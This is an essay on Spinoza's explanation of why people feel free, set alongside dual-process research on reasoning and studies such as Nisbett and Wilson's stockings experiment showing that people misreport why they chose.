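# Intuitive and Analytical Thinking, and Why People Feel Free When They Decide

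## The claim that people feel free because they do not know what moves them

Psychologists distinguish intuitive thinking, which produces an answer without steps that the thinker could report, from analytical thinking, which works through information step by step. Influences that a person never notices can affect both. Yet people usually feel, as they decide, that the choice is open and up to them. One old explanation is that people feel free because they do not know what moves them.

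Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono (2025), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, illustrate deliberation with someone in a bookshop who is wondering whether to buy a new book on sale. The shopper sets aside most of what she knows, such as her age and what she had for lunch. She considers the price, her budget and how much the book interests her, and then she decides. Until she does, both options seem available to her. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor, whom Honma and colleagues quote, describes the experience from the inside. He is conscious of factors that incline him one way or the other, and his mood and plans rule some things out. Within those limits, what he does seems to be up to him, and his decision does not feel like the mere sum of the forces acting on him.

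In *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, Balaguer (2019) calls a decision "torn" when a person has reasons for several options, has no view about which is best, and chooses without resolving the conflict. Balaguer thinks people make torn decisions many times a day, many of them small, such as whether to have cereal or yogurt or whether to walk or drive to work.

### Spinoza's explanation

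The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) held that every decision has a cause, which itself has a cause, and so on without end. He therefore denied that anyone has free will, in the sense of a power to make choices that nothing determines beforehand. He then had to explain why almost everyone believes otherwise.

Spinoza made this claim several times. In the appendix to Part I of his main work, the *Ethics*, he starts from premises he expects every reader to grant: people are born ignorant of the causes of things, they seek their own advantage, and they are conscious of seeking it. He argues that they therefore think themselves free, because they notice their desires but never think about what led them to have those desires. In a note to the second proposition of Part III, which appears in *The Reading Selection from The Ethics*, he again writes that people believe they are free because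 they are "conscious of their actions, and unconscious of the causes". He gives the examples of an infant who believes it wants milk of its own free will and a drunken man who believes he freely says things that, once sober, he would rather have kept to himself.

The best-known version of this claim is in Spinoza's letter of October 1674 to the physician Georg Hermann Schuller. He describes a stone that keeps moving after a push has ended, and supposes that it can think and knows it is striving to keep going. Because the stone is aware only of this striving, it will believe that it is completely free and moves only because it wants to. It is right that it is striving, but wrong to think that nothing else explains its motion.

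Melamed (2017), in *The Causes of Our Belief in Free Will*, argues that Spinoza's explanation needs three ingredients: a person wants something, is aware of wanting it, and does not know what causes the want. The first two are needed because a being without wants would have nothing to regard as free, and one unaware of its wants would have no beliefs about them. The third is needed because someone who saw every cause of her wants would experience them as completely explained, much as she experiences the movement of her body in an elevator.

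People can feel free even when they know some of the causes of their action. Melamed raises his right hand and knows that he does so to illustrate a point. But he could have illustrated it just as well with his left hand, or by moving the right one down, and he finds it hard to say why he did neither. The causes he knows about narrow the options but leave more than one. He thinks the experience of freedom arises in this gap between the causes people know about and the action they take.

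### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Spinoza's explanation combines claims that need separate evidence:

- Decisions depend on unconscious processes.
- People are unaware of what causes their decisions.
- That unawareness produces the feeling of freedom.

Suppose the shopper buys the book because it is half price. For her to notice this, her brain had to turn the marks on a sticker into a number and retrieve some idea of what books usually cost, and she could observe none of that going on. Still, if a friend asks why she bought it, she will say that it was cheap, and she will be right, because at full price she would have left it on the table. Her decision depended on unconscious processes and she was aware of its cause. (Being aware of a cause, in the sense that matters here, means being able to report, when someone asks properly, that a given factor influenced the decision.)

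In another version of the story, the book's place on the table by the door was the deciding factor, and she has no idea of this. Her ignorance of this cause need not be what makes her decision feel free. It may feel free because nobody hurried her, she liked the book and she could easily afford it. We could test this by telling her about the table's influence. If her choice still feels just as free, her ignorance was not producing the feeling.

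Balaguer calls it virtually undeniable that unconscious mental states and unnoticed brain processes influence what people do. Even if he is right, people's ignorance of these influences may not be why they feel free.

### From not seeing a cause to seeing no cause

Kissel (2022), in *Thinking Reasonably about Indeterministic Choice Beliefs*, distinguishes an experience that does not present a choice as necessitated from one that presents it as not necessitated. Spinoza's modern followers claim only that people have the first kind. But in many other cases people do not experience an event as necessitated, and they still do not conclude that it wasn't. Kissel gives the example of seeing a ball land in a potted plant just before the lights in the room go out. The observer does not see anything make the lights go out, but assumes there was a cause they have not found. Spinoza's followers therefore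 need to explain why a person who finds no sufficient cause of her own choice would not also assume a hidden one.

The usual reply is that people trust their view of their own minds far more than their view of how their brains work. The philosopher Shaun Nichols gives this reply. According to the review of his book *Bound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that people look inward, find no cause that determines their choice, and take this as evidence that there is none. The inference is sensible if one assumes that looking inward would have revealed any such cause.

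People think they can usually see what leads them to a decision, but they do not assume that they would notice everything. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Kozuch and Nichols (2011) asked 99 undergraduates to rate two statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One was that a person who pays attention to her thought processes can usually see what leads her to a decision, and the other was the same claim about an urge. The students agreed more strongly about decisions (an average of 5.47) than about urges (4.69). In another of their experiments, however, students tended to agree that someone could decide to go outside and not know why, even while paying close attention to his thoughts and feelings.

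Kissel thinks the reply fails in any case. People also overrate how well they understand locks and bicycles, but they do not conclude that a bicycle moves without sufficient causes. A much stronger illusion of understanding our own choices would explain the feeling of freedom, but he sees no good scientific evidence for one. This seems to me the most serious gap in the explanation as Spinoza left it, and it leaves room for other accounts of where the feeling comes from.

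Barry (2016), in *Spinoza and the Feeling of Freedom*, draws on Spinoza's own writings to argue that feeling free depends on the mind's wavering between options as well as on ignorance of causes. Moauro (2023), in *Spinoza on Freedom, Feeling Free, and Acting for the Good*, illustrates the idea with breakfast. He sometimes eats cereal at home and sometimes has a pastry and a cappuccino at a bar, so mornings remind him of both. He cannot picture himself doing both at once, so his mind wavers between them. He then mistakes this wavering for an ability to do either.

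In Kissel's own account, people draw a mistaken inference from their reasons. Someone who has resolved to eat wholesome food may have to choose among three wholesome dishes. Her reasons do not require any one of them, so she wrongly concludes that prior causes cannot have made her choice inevitable. Deery, in *Why people believe in indeterminist free will*, traces that belief to people's habit of imagining possible futures to guide what they do. All these accounts rely largely on something other than ignorance, though none makes ignorance irrelevant. If the diner could see prior causes necessitating her choice, for example, she would not make the inference Kissel describes.

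### What a person might not know

"Unaware of the causes" also covers several kinds of ignorance. Philosophers use the term introspection for learning about one's own mind from the inside, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Introspection* (2010) notes that no major contemporary philosopher thinks it reaches everything in the mind. Even the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose work is the standard source for doubts about self-knowledge, deny only that people can observe the causes and processes behind their attitudes and behaviour. They accept that people know the attitudes themselves, and their current sensations, with near certainty. The shopper knows that she wants the book, but she may not know what caused her to want it or how it did so.

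She might miss an outside influence, such as the book's position on the table. She might notice every relevant factor and be wrong about the weight she gives to each. Suppose she in effect computes

score = (a × how good the price is) + (b × how interesting the book looks)

and buys when the score passes some threshold. She could be quite right that price and interest both counted, and believe that *b* is much larger than *a* when the reverse is true. Or she might be mistaken about the rule. Perhaps she adds nothing up, and simply rejects every book above a certain price before asking whether the rest look interesting. The two rules will often lead to the same purchase, so she cannot read off from one purchase which of them she followed. The factors, their weights and the rule together make up what one can call her choice process.

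Finally, she does not know what her neurons are doing. This ignorance is complete, and it is the same for everyone all the time. A person who hands over her wallet to a robber knows as little about her neurons as a person who picks a novel. Ignorance of brain activity therefore cannot explain why one of these choices feels freer than the other, though it might be necessary for any choice to feel free. If ignorance explains the differences, it must be ignorance of something that people know about in some decisions and not in others.

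### What people might mean by "free"

The feeling of freedom, like the ignorance, takes more than one form. When the shopper says that nothing constrained her, she may mean only that she felt no pressure from others and did not act against her own wishes. In his letter about the stone, Spinoza grants that people are sometimes unconstrained, if constraint means acting against one's will, but he denies that they ever act without necessity. The shopper's report may therefore be correct, and ignorance is not needed to explain it.

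She may mean instead that she could have left the book where it was. This is leeway freedom, the ability to choose otherwise. Or she may mean that she was the origin of the choice, which is source freedom. She can doubt one without doubting the other. If she learns that a friend's passing remark made her want to buy the book, she may feel as sure as before that she could have refused, but somewhat less sure that the choice began with her.

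Philosophers disagree about what the world must be like for such feelings to be accurate. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. Compatibilists think free will can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilists think it cannot. Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono set out compatibilist and incompatibilist readings of the leeway feeling. If the shopper feels that she could have left the book with everything up to that moment exactly the same, determinism would make her feeling false. If she feels that she would have left it had she wanted to, or that for all she knew she might still leave it, determinism would not make her feeling false. The last reading also involves ignorance, but about what she will choose, however much she knows about why.

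The experience of source freedom can also be described in two ways. O'Connor describes feeling like the origin of a choice that nothing earlier settled, and determinism rules out such an origin. The philosopher Tim Bayne suggests a more modest experience, in which a person feels that her own beliefs and desires bring the choice about, as they could in a deterministic world.

### Two predictions

If people feel free because they do not know what causes their choices, they should feel freer when those causes are hidden than when they are visible. They should also feel less free when hidden causes become visible.

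Spinoza would have restricted the predictions to cases where people see the particular causes of a particular choice clearly enough that those causes appear to account for it. Melamed thinks that on Spinoza's account people can never lose the belief in free will, and he compares it to the way the sun still looks close to someone who has learned how far away it is. He also describes a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who checks his front door twenty or thirty times whenever he leaves home. The man accepts the diagnosis, but if he is asked a second before the next check whether he could leave the door alone, he will say yes. So it would be no objection to Spinoza if people still felt free after a lecture on determinism, or even after hearing in general terms what drives them.

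That makes them harder to test than they look. An experimenter can usually reveal only one influence out of many, so a shopper who hears about the table still does not know about the others. If she feels just as free as before, this counts against the idea that each hidden cause adds to the feeling, but a defender of Spinoza can reply that she was still ignorant of other causes. If she feels less free, there is more than one possible explanation. Telling her that the shop arranged its tables to influence her reveals a cause, but it also tells her that somebody was trying to steer her, and she may resent that more than she minds the cause.

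## Reasoning experiments: how intuitive and analytical thinking differ

The modern distinction between intuitive and analytical thinking grew partly out of evidence that people explain their own reasoning wrongly. In 1975 the psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans compared people's answers to a logic puzzle with the reasons they gave for them. The reasons did not fit the answers, and Wason and Evans proposed that one kind of thinking had produced the answers and another the reasons. Nisbett and Wilson published their better-known experiment with shoppers and stockings two years later.

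### Four cards and a rule

The puzzle was Wason's four-card selection task, which Lucas (2007) describes in *Relevance and Rationalisation in the Wason Selection Task*. Every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards on the table show A, D, 3 and 7, and the experimenter states the rule that if there is an A on one side of a card, there is a 3 on the other. The participant must choose which cards she would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

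The right answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would break the rule. The A card might have a number other than 3 on its back, and the 7 card might have an A. The D card cannot break the rule, which applies only to cards with an A. The 3 card cannot break it either, because an A on its back would fit the rule and the rule does not apply to any other letter. Fewer than 10% of people give the right answer, and most choose either A and 3 or A alone.

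Wason first thought that people were trying to prove the rule true when they should have been looking for a card that would break it. In 1973 Evans and Lynch tested this by putting negatives into the rule. Suppose the rule is that if there is an A on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other. A card with an A and a 3 would break it, so the right cards to turn are A and 3. Someone who wants to confirm the rule should choose A and 7. But people kept choosing A and 3. They picked whichever cards the rule mentioned, which happens to give the right answer with this negative rule. Psychologists call this tendency matching bias.

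Wason and Evans used this to test people's explanations by giving participants both the plain rule and the negative one and asking them to justify their choices. People chose the same cards for both rules but gave different reasons. They talked about proving the plain rule but disproving the negative one, which is the right reason to turn over those cards. If they had chosen the 3 under the negative rule because they understood disproof, they should have chosen the 7 under the plain rule. Wason and Evans concluded that people had chosen the cards by unconscious matching and then rationalised their choices.

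The next year, in a more direct test, Evans and Wason gave separate groups of people different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whatever solution they were given, and were generally very confident that those reasons were right. The experiment shows that people can easily produce plausible reasons, and that their confidence is weak evidence that the reasons are right. It doesn't show that people's explanations of their own choices are false, because nobody was explaining a choice of their own.

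Evans then argued that matching determines which cards seem relevant, and that people spend their conscious effort justifying their choice of those cards. If so, they should look longer at the cards they end up choosing. Lucas tracked people's eye movements in several experiments with about thirty participants each, and they did look longer at those cards, though the difference was always small. When other participants thought aloud, they also talked more about both sides of the cards they chose. These results fit Evans's theory, but someone who chose a card *because* she had thought about it would also look at it longer. Lucas accepts that a rival theory, in which people seek the most informative cards, gives a compelling account of what participants said aloud, but she thinks Evans's theory better explains her results as a whole.

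People do much better on some versions of the task. Griggs and Cox (1982) asked participants in Florida to imagine they were police officers checking a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. On Evans's account, they need not have reasoned any more logically than people do on other versions, because the police story reminded them what breaking a drinking law looks like. If he is right, people can be as unaware of what led them to an answer when it is correct as when it is wrong.

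### What defines the two types

Over the following decades theorists attached many more features to the distinction. They described intuitive thinking as fast, unconscious, associative and prone to bias, and analytical thinking as slow, conscious, rule-based and usually correct. Critics objected that these features often come apart. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, largely agreed, and they kept only a few features as definitions:

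| | Intuitive (Type 1) | Analytical (Type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs autonomously; does not require working memory | Requires working memory; involves mental simulation and "cognitive decoupling" |
| Features that often go along with these | Fast, unconscious, associative, biased | Slow, conscious, rule-based, correct |

Working memory holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. Cognitive decoupling means thinking through a supposition while keeping it separate from what one believes. For example, someone working out how she would pay the rent if she lost her job has to keep the imagined job loss in mind without believing it has happened.

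Speed does not define the difference between intuitive and analytical thinking, because it also depends on how many steps a process takes. An adult who adds 17 and 5 by going up to 20 and then adding the remaining 2 might need only a second, but she has to hold the 2 in working memory while she does it. A vague sense that a stranger looks familiar can take a while to form, even though it involves no deliberate work.

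Evans and Stanovich do not use consciousness to distinguish intuitive from analytical thinking, because people disagree about what consciousness is and because both types of thinking have conscious and unconscious aspects. People are conscious of an intuitive answer once it comes to mind. Someone doing a sum in her head is conscious of the numbers but not of how she retrieves them from memory.

So the definitions do not settle whether people know what causes their answers. Working memory is still relevant, because a person can usually report an intermediate result she has just held in it, while a process that never used it leaves her with no such record.

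Evans and Stanovich also dropped the popular labels "System 1" and "System 2", partly because many different processes count as intuitive. Habits, practised skills and specialised mental abilities may have little in common except that they run automatically. In the theory Evans and Stanovich prefer, these processes produce a default answer, which analytical thinking may then change. Other theorists think both types of thinking run in parallel from the start.

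### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Call the price of the ball *x* dollars. The bat then costs *x* + 1, and

*x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10

2*x* = 0.10

*x* = 0.05

so the ball costs 5 cents.

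On the traditional account, people who get this right first think of 10 cents, then deliberate, notice the mistake and correct it. This account assumes that when two answers to a problem conflict, intuition can produce only one of them, and the other requires deliberation. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls this assumption "exclusivity".

There was evidence that some answers required deliberation. In many studies, people who gave these answers took longer and scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. Time pressure, or a second task that occupied their memory, often made such answers less common. But the effects were smaller than one would expect if intuition could not produce the right answer. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) put constraints like these on people solving a wide range of classic problems, and De Neys reports that accuracy fell only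 from 62% to 52%. Apparently, most people who could solve the problems with time to think could still solve them without it.

### Answering the same question twice

In 2011 Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced a method that records both a person's first answer to a problem and her final one. The participant reads a problem and gives the first answer that comes to mind. Experimenters usually impose a tight deadline on this answer, make her remember something unrelated, or both. The deadline leaves little time to deliberate, and the memory task takes up working memory she would need to do so. She then sees the same problem again, with nothing to remember, and can think for as long as she likes before giving a final answer.

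De Neys reports that people who answer the bat-and-ball problem correctly after deliberating typically gave the right answer, 5 cents, at the start, and that other classic tasks show the same pattern. Some people first answer 10 cents and correct themselves by thinking about it, but they are the exception. If deliberation were what produced correct answers, they would be the usual case. Studies of moral dilemmas and of sharing money have found the same pattern. For instance, people who decide after reflection that one person may be sacrificed to save five have usually given that answer under pressure too.

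Many people wrongly answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem and stick to it. But even people who get problems like this wrong often seem to sense that something is off. In one such problem, people choose which of two trays to draw a marble from, and a red marble wins a prize. The small tray has 1 red marble out of 10 and the large one has 9 out of 100, so the small tray gives the better chance, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. In a control version, the large tray has 11 red marbles out of 100, so choosing it is correct. People who choose the large tray tend to be slower and less confident in the first version than in the control, though some studies have failed to find such differences. Part of their thinking seems to respond to the proportions, even though their answer doesn't reflect them.

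People might deliberate briefly before giving their first answer. Researchers have tried shorter deadlines and heavier memory loads to prevent this, and the results have mostly stayed the same. But De Neys admits that such tests can never fully rule out deliberation. No dual-process theory specifies how many seconds of thought count as deliberation, so a defender of exclusivity can always say that the deadline was too long.

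The most interesting result about self-knowledge comes from Bago and De Neys (2019), who asked people to justify both their first and their final answers. People could usually explain a correct final answer, but they often struggled to explain a correct first answer, even though it was the same answer. Those who struggled had the right answer before they had an argument for it. The argument they gave later may have been sound, and may even have been why they kept the answer, but it is unlikely to be how they first reached it.

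### When people start to deliberate

De Neys also has a theoretical objection to exclusivity. If deliberation is supposed to begin when an intuitive answer conflicts with the deliberate answer, a person would have to deliberate before they could detect the conflict. Adding a third process to compare the two answers does not help, because it would also need the deliberate answer. People could avoid the problem by deliberating all the time, but then they would lose the speed and ease that make intuition useful.

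His solution is that intuition can produce both answers. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends largely on how much practice has tied that answer to that kind of problem. The person's uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. She starts to deliberate when *U* rises above some threshold, and stops when it falls below it again.

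Suppose the threshold is 0.7. For one person, "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" a strength of 0.3, so *U* is 0.4 and she answers 10 cents without deliberating. For someone with more practice, the strengths might be 0.2 and 0.9. *U* is then 0.3, and she answers 5 cents just as quickly. A third person has strengths of 0.8 and 0.7, which makes *U* 0.9, so he starts deliberating. He works out that 10 cents would bring the total to $1.20, and the strength of that answer drops to 0.2. *U* falls to 0.5 and he stops deliberating.

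The same formula applies to choices that have no right answer. De Neys imagines a cafeteria customer who likes ice cream and cupcakes equally and has to pick one. He might try to remember what he had last time, or pick the cupcake because it has blueberries, which are healthy. His situation is close to what Balaguer calls a torn decision. The customer finds a reason because he needs one to choose, and a different reason might have worked just as well.

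De Neys presents this as a first sketch, with details still uncertain. As it stands, two weak intuitions of equal strength cause as much uncertainty as two strong ones. He suggests that one might multiply *U* by both strengths, so that a pair of intuitions at 0.1 gives 0.01 and a pair at 0.9 gives 0.81. But then someone who faces an unfamiliar question and has no intuition about it would have an uncertainty of zero, just when she most needs to think. There is also little direct evidence yet that correct intuitions come from practice, although De Neys calls some recent training studies promising.

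### Is the fast answer really logical?

People may give logically correct answers quickly without using logic to reach them. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, argue that many apparent "logical intuitions" come from simpler rules of thumb that happen to agree with logic on the problems researchers use.

Kosourikhina and Handley start from an argument that many people accept: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, since humans also need water and are not flowers. They cite studies in which about 60–70% of people accepted abstract arguments of this form. One explanation is another kind of matching, in which people accept an argument when the positive or negative terms in its conclusion pair up with those in its premises.

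The two explanations lead to different predictions. If people have an intuitive grasp of logic, the argument about roses should cause conflict, because its conclusion is believable but does not follow. If they rely on matching, they will both believe the conclusion and feel that it follows, so there should be no conflict. The argument about humans should cause conflict instead, because matching makes a plainly false conclusion seem to follow. Kosourikhina and Handley point to earlier work in which people mostly showed this reversed pattern on invalid arguments. They also cite studies in which people seemed to like valid statements more than invalid ones, until the experimenters controlled for features such as repeated words.

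Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) defend the opposing view in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*. They told participants, for example, that one person in a group of 995 IT engineers and 5 boxers was strong, and asked how likely this person was to be a boxer. They sometimes instructed participants to go by the numbers and ignore the stereotype, and sometimes to do the reverse. If people need to deliberate to take account of the numbers, they should have no trouble ignoring them when going by the stereotype.

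But the numbers did interfere. Zhu and colleagues scored the estimates of 45 participants so that higher scores meant closer agreement with the instruction. Scores averaged 83 when the numbers and the stereotype pointed to the same group and 61 when they pointed to different ones. Conflict also increased response times from about 6.1 to 7.6 seconds. The effect did not differ significantly between the two instructions. In a second experiment, with 41 people and less lopsided groups of around 700 and 300, conflict lowered the scores from 67 to 57.

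This is decent evidence that people find it hard to disregard such numbers. It is weaker evidence that they process them intuitively, because six or seven seconds is long enough for some deliberation and the participants had no memory task to prevent it. They could also favour the group with the bigger number beside its name without understanding much about probability.

De Neys accepts that intuition may track surface features that usually accompany logical validity. If so, he and his critics disagree less than they seem to. People can often give the correct answer without deliberating, but it is still unclear how much of that ability should be called logical.

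### One process or two

Some psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of thinking. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested whether a single mathematical model could describe both kinds of decision. In their online experiment, 128 people chose between two stocks 60 times. Each time, they saw four experts' predictions of whether each stock would do well, and how often each expert had been right before. Forst and Glöckner told 67 participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to take their time and make conscious, considered decisions.

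In one of the 60 problems, the experts' recommendations looked like this:

| Expert's past accuracy | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | good | good |
| 87% | good | bad |
| 76% | bad | good |
| 60% | bad | good |

A person could use several rules to choose between the stocks. She could follow the most accurate expert who distinguishes between them, which favours A. She could count recommendations, which favours B by three to two. Or she could weight each expert by how far their accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing, adding the weight for "good" and subtracting it for "bad". This favours A, which scores 37 + 37 − 26 − 10 = 38, while B scores 37 − 37 + 26 + 10 = 36.

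Forst and Glöckner compared these rules with a network model. In the network, the experts and the stocks are points connected by links, and each link either raises or lowers the activity of the points it joins. Activity flows back and forth through all the links at once until the network settles, and the stock with more activity is the predicted choice. Because different rules often lead to the same choice, Forst and Glöckner also looked at how long people took and how confident they were. Under the step-by-step rules that use every recommendation, every problem should take about the same time, since each contains the same number of recommendations. The network takes longer to settle when the evidence is more evenly balanced.

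People told to deliberate took 9.2 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 for the others, and agreed with the statistically best answer more often (91% against 87%). They also described their decisions as more conscious. But the mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups. A version of the network best fitted 59% of participants, the weighted sum 28%, and the simpler rules the remaining 13%. People in both groups were slower when the evidence was closely balanced. The network predicted choices, decision times and confidence better in the deliberating group, whereas it should have fitted that group worse if deliberation meant switching to step-by-step rules.

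So people can take longer, decide better and feel more conscious of what they are doing while still combining the evidence in much the same way. This matters for self-knowledge because someone who feels she is consciously weighing the evidence may not be combining it in steps she could describe.

The result is weaker evidence against dual-process theories in general. A study of 128 people could have missed a small difference in strategies. The recommendations were all on the screen at once, which suits a process that takes everything in together. Long multiplication would be harder to do that way. Most importantly, neither group had to do without working memory, which Evans and Stanovich use to define the distinction. Forst and Glöckner accept that their findings do not rule out qualitatively different processes. De Neys thinks his own argument holds whether intuition and deliberation differ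 in kind or only in degree.

### What people can report about their thinking

People who answer the bat-and-ball problem immediately are conscious of their answer but usually not of what brought it to mind. This is true whether they say 5 cents or 10, and whether the answer came from a grasp of logic or a rule of thumb.

People can report more about how they reached an answer when they deliberate than when they answer intuitively. De Neys gives the example of multiplying 220 by 30. Someone can multiply 22 by 3 to get 66, count two zeros, and append them to get 6,600. They have to remember the 66 while counting the zeros, so afterwards they can describe their steps quite accurately.

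But she reached parts of it without deliberating. She probably just remembered that 3 times 2 is 6, and the idea of setting the zeros aside came to her without her first deciding to have it. A forum post called *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* generalizes this point, describing analytical thinking as using working memory to chain together the outputs of other processes. In De Neys's model, deliberation similarly works by strengthening or weakening intuitions, or by adding new ones.

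The same goes for everyday decisions. The shopper in the bookshop may remember comparing the price with her budget and then deciding to buy. Each step may have happened and mattered. But she cannot say why she thought of her budget and not of the six unread novels beside her bed. She might not have bought the book if she had thought of them, but they didn't come to mind, so she never weighed them.

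Her reasons may also have come too late to affect her decision. The people who explained their choice of cards by talking about disproof gave a good argument, but they would apparently have chosen the same cards without it. Looking for reasons in order to decide may feel much like looking for reasons to support a decision already made.

Even after deliberating, people usually cannot tell why particular options and reasons occurred to them, so a defender of Spinoza could expect both considered and snap choices to feel free.

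## Experiments in which people misreport why they chose

Evans and Wason had given people solutions to justify. To learn whether people also misexplain their own choices, a psychologist needs to know what caused a choice without relying on the chooser's explanation. Usually, an experimenter changes one detail of a situation for some people and not for others, or lays out identical goods so that only their position differs. If people's behaviour varies with that detail, the detail influenced it. The experimenter then asks them why they acted as they did and, if they don't mention the detail, whether it affected them.

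In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier research and used this method in a series of small studies of their own. They took both as evidence that people cannot observe the causes of their own behaviour.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the best-known of these studies, interviewers posing as market researchers asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Nisbett and Wilson had tried to influence people by changing how the garments smelled, but that failed, and they discovered the effect of position by accident. Their 1977 paper reports only that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the share who chose each pair, taken from a report Wilson and Nisbett published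 in 1978. The last column converts each share into a number of people out of the 52.

| Position of the pair | Share of choices | People |
|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | 12% | 6 |
| Second | 17% | 9 |
| Third | 31% | 16 |
| Rightmost | 40% | 21 |

If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. Yet nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position might have affected it, almost everyone said no, often with a worried look, as if they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a lunatic.

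In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples from various categories. Some had memorised "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them think of Tide when the experimenter asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

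When the experimenters asked directly, about a third of participants agreed that the word pairs had probably influenced them. But these answers bore little relation to the real influence. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many people reported one as the word pairs could have affected.

People also cited influences that had no effect. Students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Both versions had the same emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact.

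Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Most of the details they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant had one.

### Explaining oneself as an outsider would

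Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people cannot observe what moved them, they judge which causes are plausible, using beliefs they share with others about why people do things. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't there, which an outsider might not know.

The theory allows that people are sometimes right about their reasons. If a stranger hits someone and walks away, the victim will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger, because the blow is easy to remember and an obvious reason for dislike. The theory predicts that people will be wrong when the real cause seems implausible, or when something that had no effect seems like a plausible cause. The order in which someone looks at things, for example, is a cause that seems too trivial to matter.

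The theory also predicts that outsiders will explain a person's judgments roughly as well as she does. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women made four judgments about the applicant and said how much each detail had affected each one. Observers who never saw the file estimated how such details would affect their own judgments.

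The figures below are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' estimates | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but the observers did equally well (0.98). On the other judgments both groups did badly. The spilled coffee, for example, had a large effect on how flexible the applicant seemed, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the readers did not realise this.

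Each of these correlations compares averages for only five details, and with five points a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that the readers knew nothing about what had affected them. The averages also hide any reader who knew what had affected her but was affected differently from the others.

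Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This is a reasonable test of whether people learn about causes by looking inward, but it is too strict for Spinoza's explanation. A reader who correctly infers that the academic record impressed her is not ignorant of that cause. Even if Nisbett and Wilson were right about everything, people would still know many of the causes of their decisions.

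Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reject the claim that observers can explain a choice as well as the person who made it, citing later studies in which the choosers did better. Wilson retreated from the strongest version of the 1977 argument in his book *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), where he accepted that when conscious thinking causes a response, the person has a kind of access to the cause that others lack. In a short essay that reuses the 1977 title, Nisbett (2006) held to the general conclusion that people are "very unreliable informants" about why they acted as they did.

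### Were the shoppers wrong?

Position may have influenced only some of the shoppers. Moving 11 people from the two pairs on the left to the two on the right would be enough to turn an even split into the one in the table. If only those 11 were affected, the other 41 were right to say that position had not influenced them. Since virtually everyone denied it, some people must have been wrong, but nobody can tell which. Similarly, in the detergent experiment, about half of those who named Tide after seeing the cue would presumably have named it anyway, and one of them may well have thought of it because his mother used it.

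An older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe avoids most of this difficulty. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. After someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked past. The person typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Because people had been stuck for so long, the hint probably helped most of them individually, yet fewer than a third mentioned it, even after persistent questioning. Maier showed some people a useless hint before the real one, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped them and the real one had not.

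Newell and Shanks have a different objection to the stocking study, which they take from a 1978 paper by Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller. Shoppers usually looked at the pairs one at a time from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the previous one and prefers the new pair when it is no worse, she will end up with the last pair, because they are all identical. She is right to say she chose on quality, since she judged quality throughout, and position mattered only because it set the order. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice.

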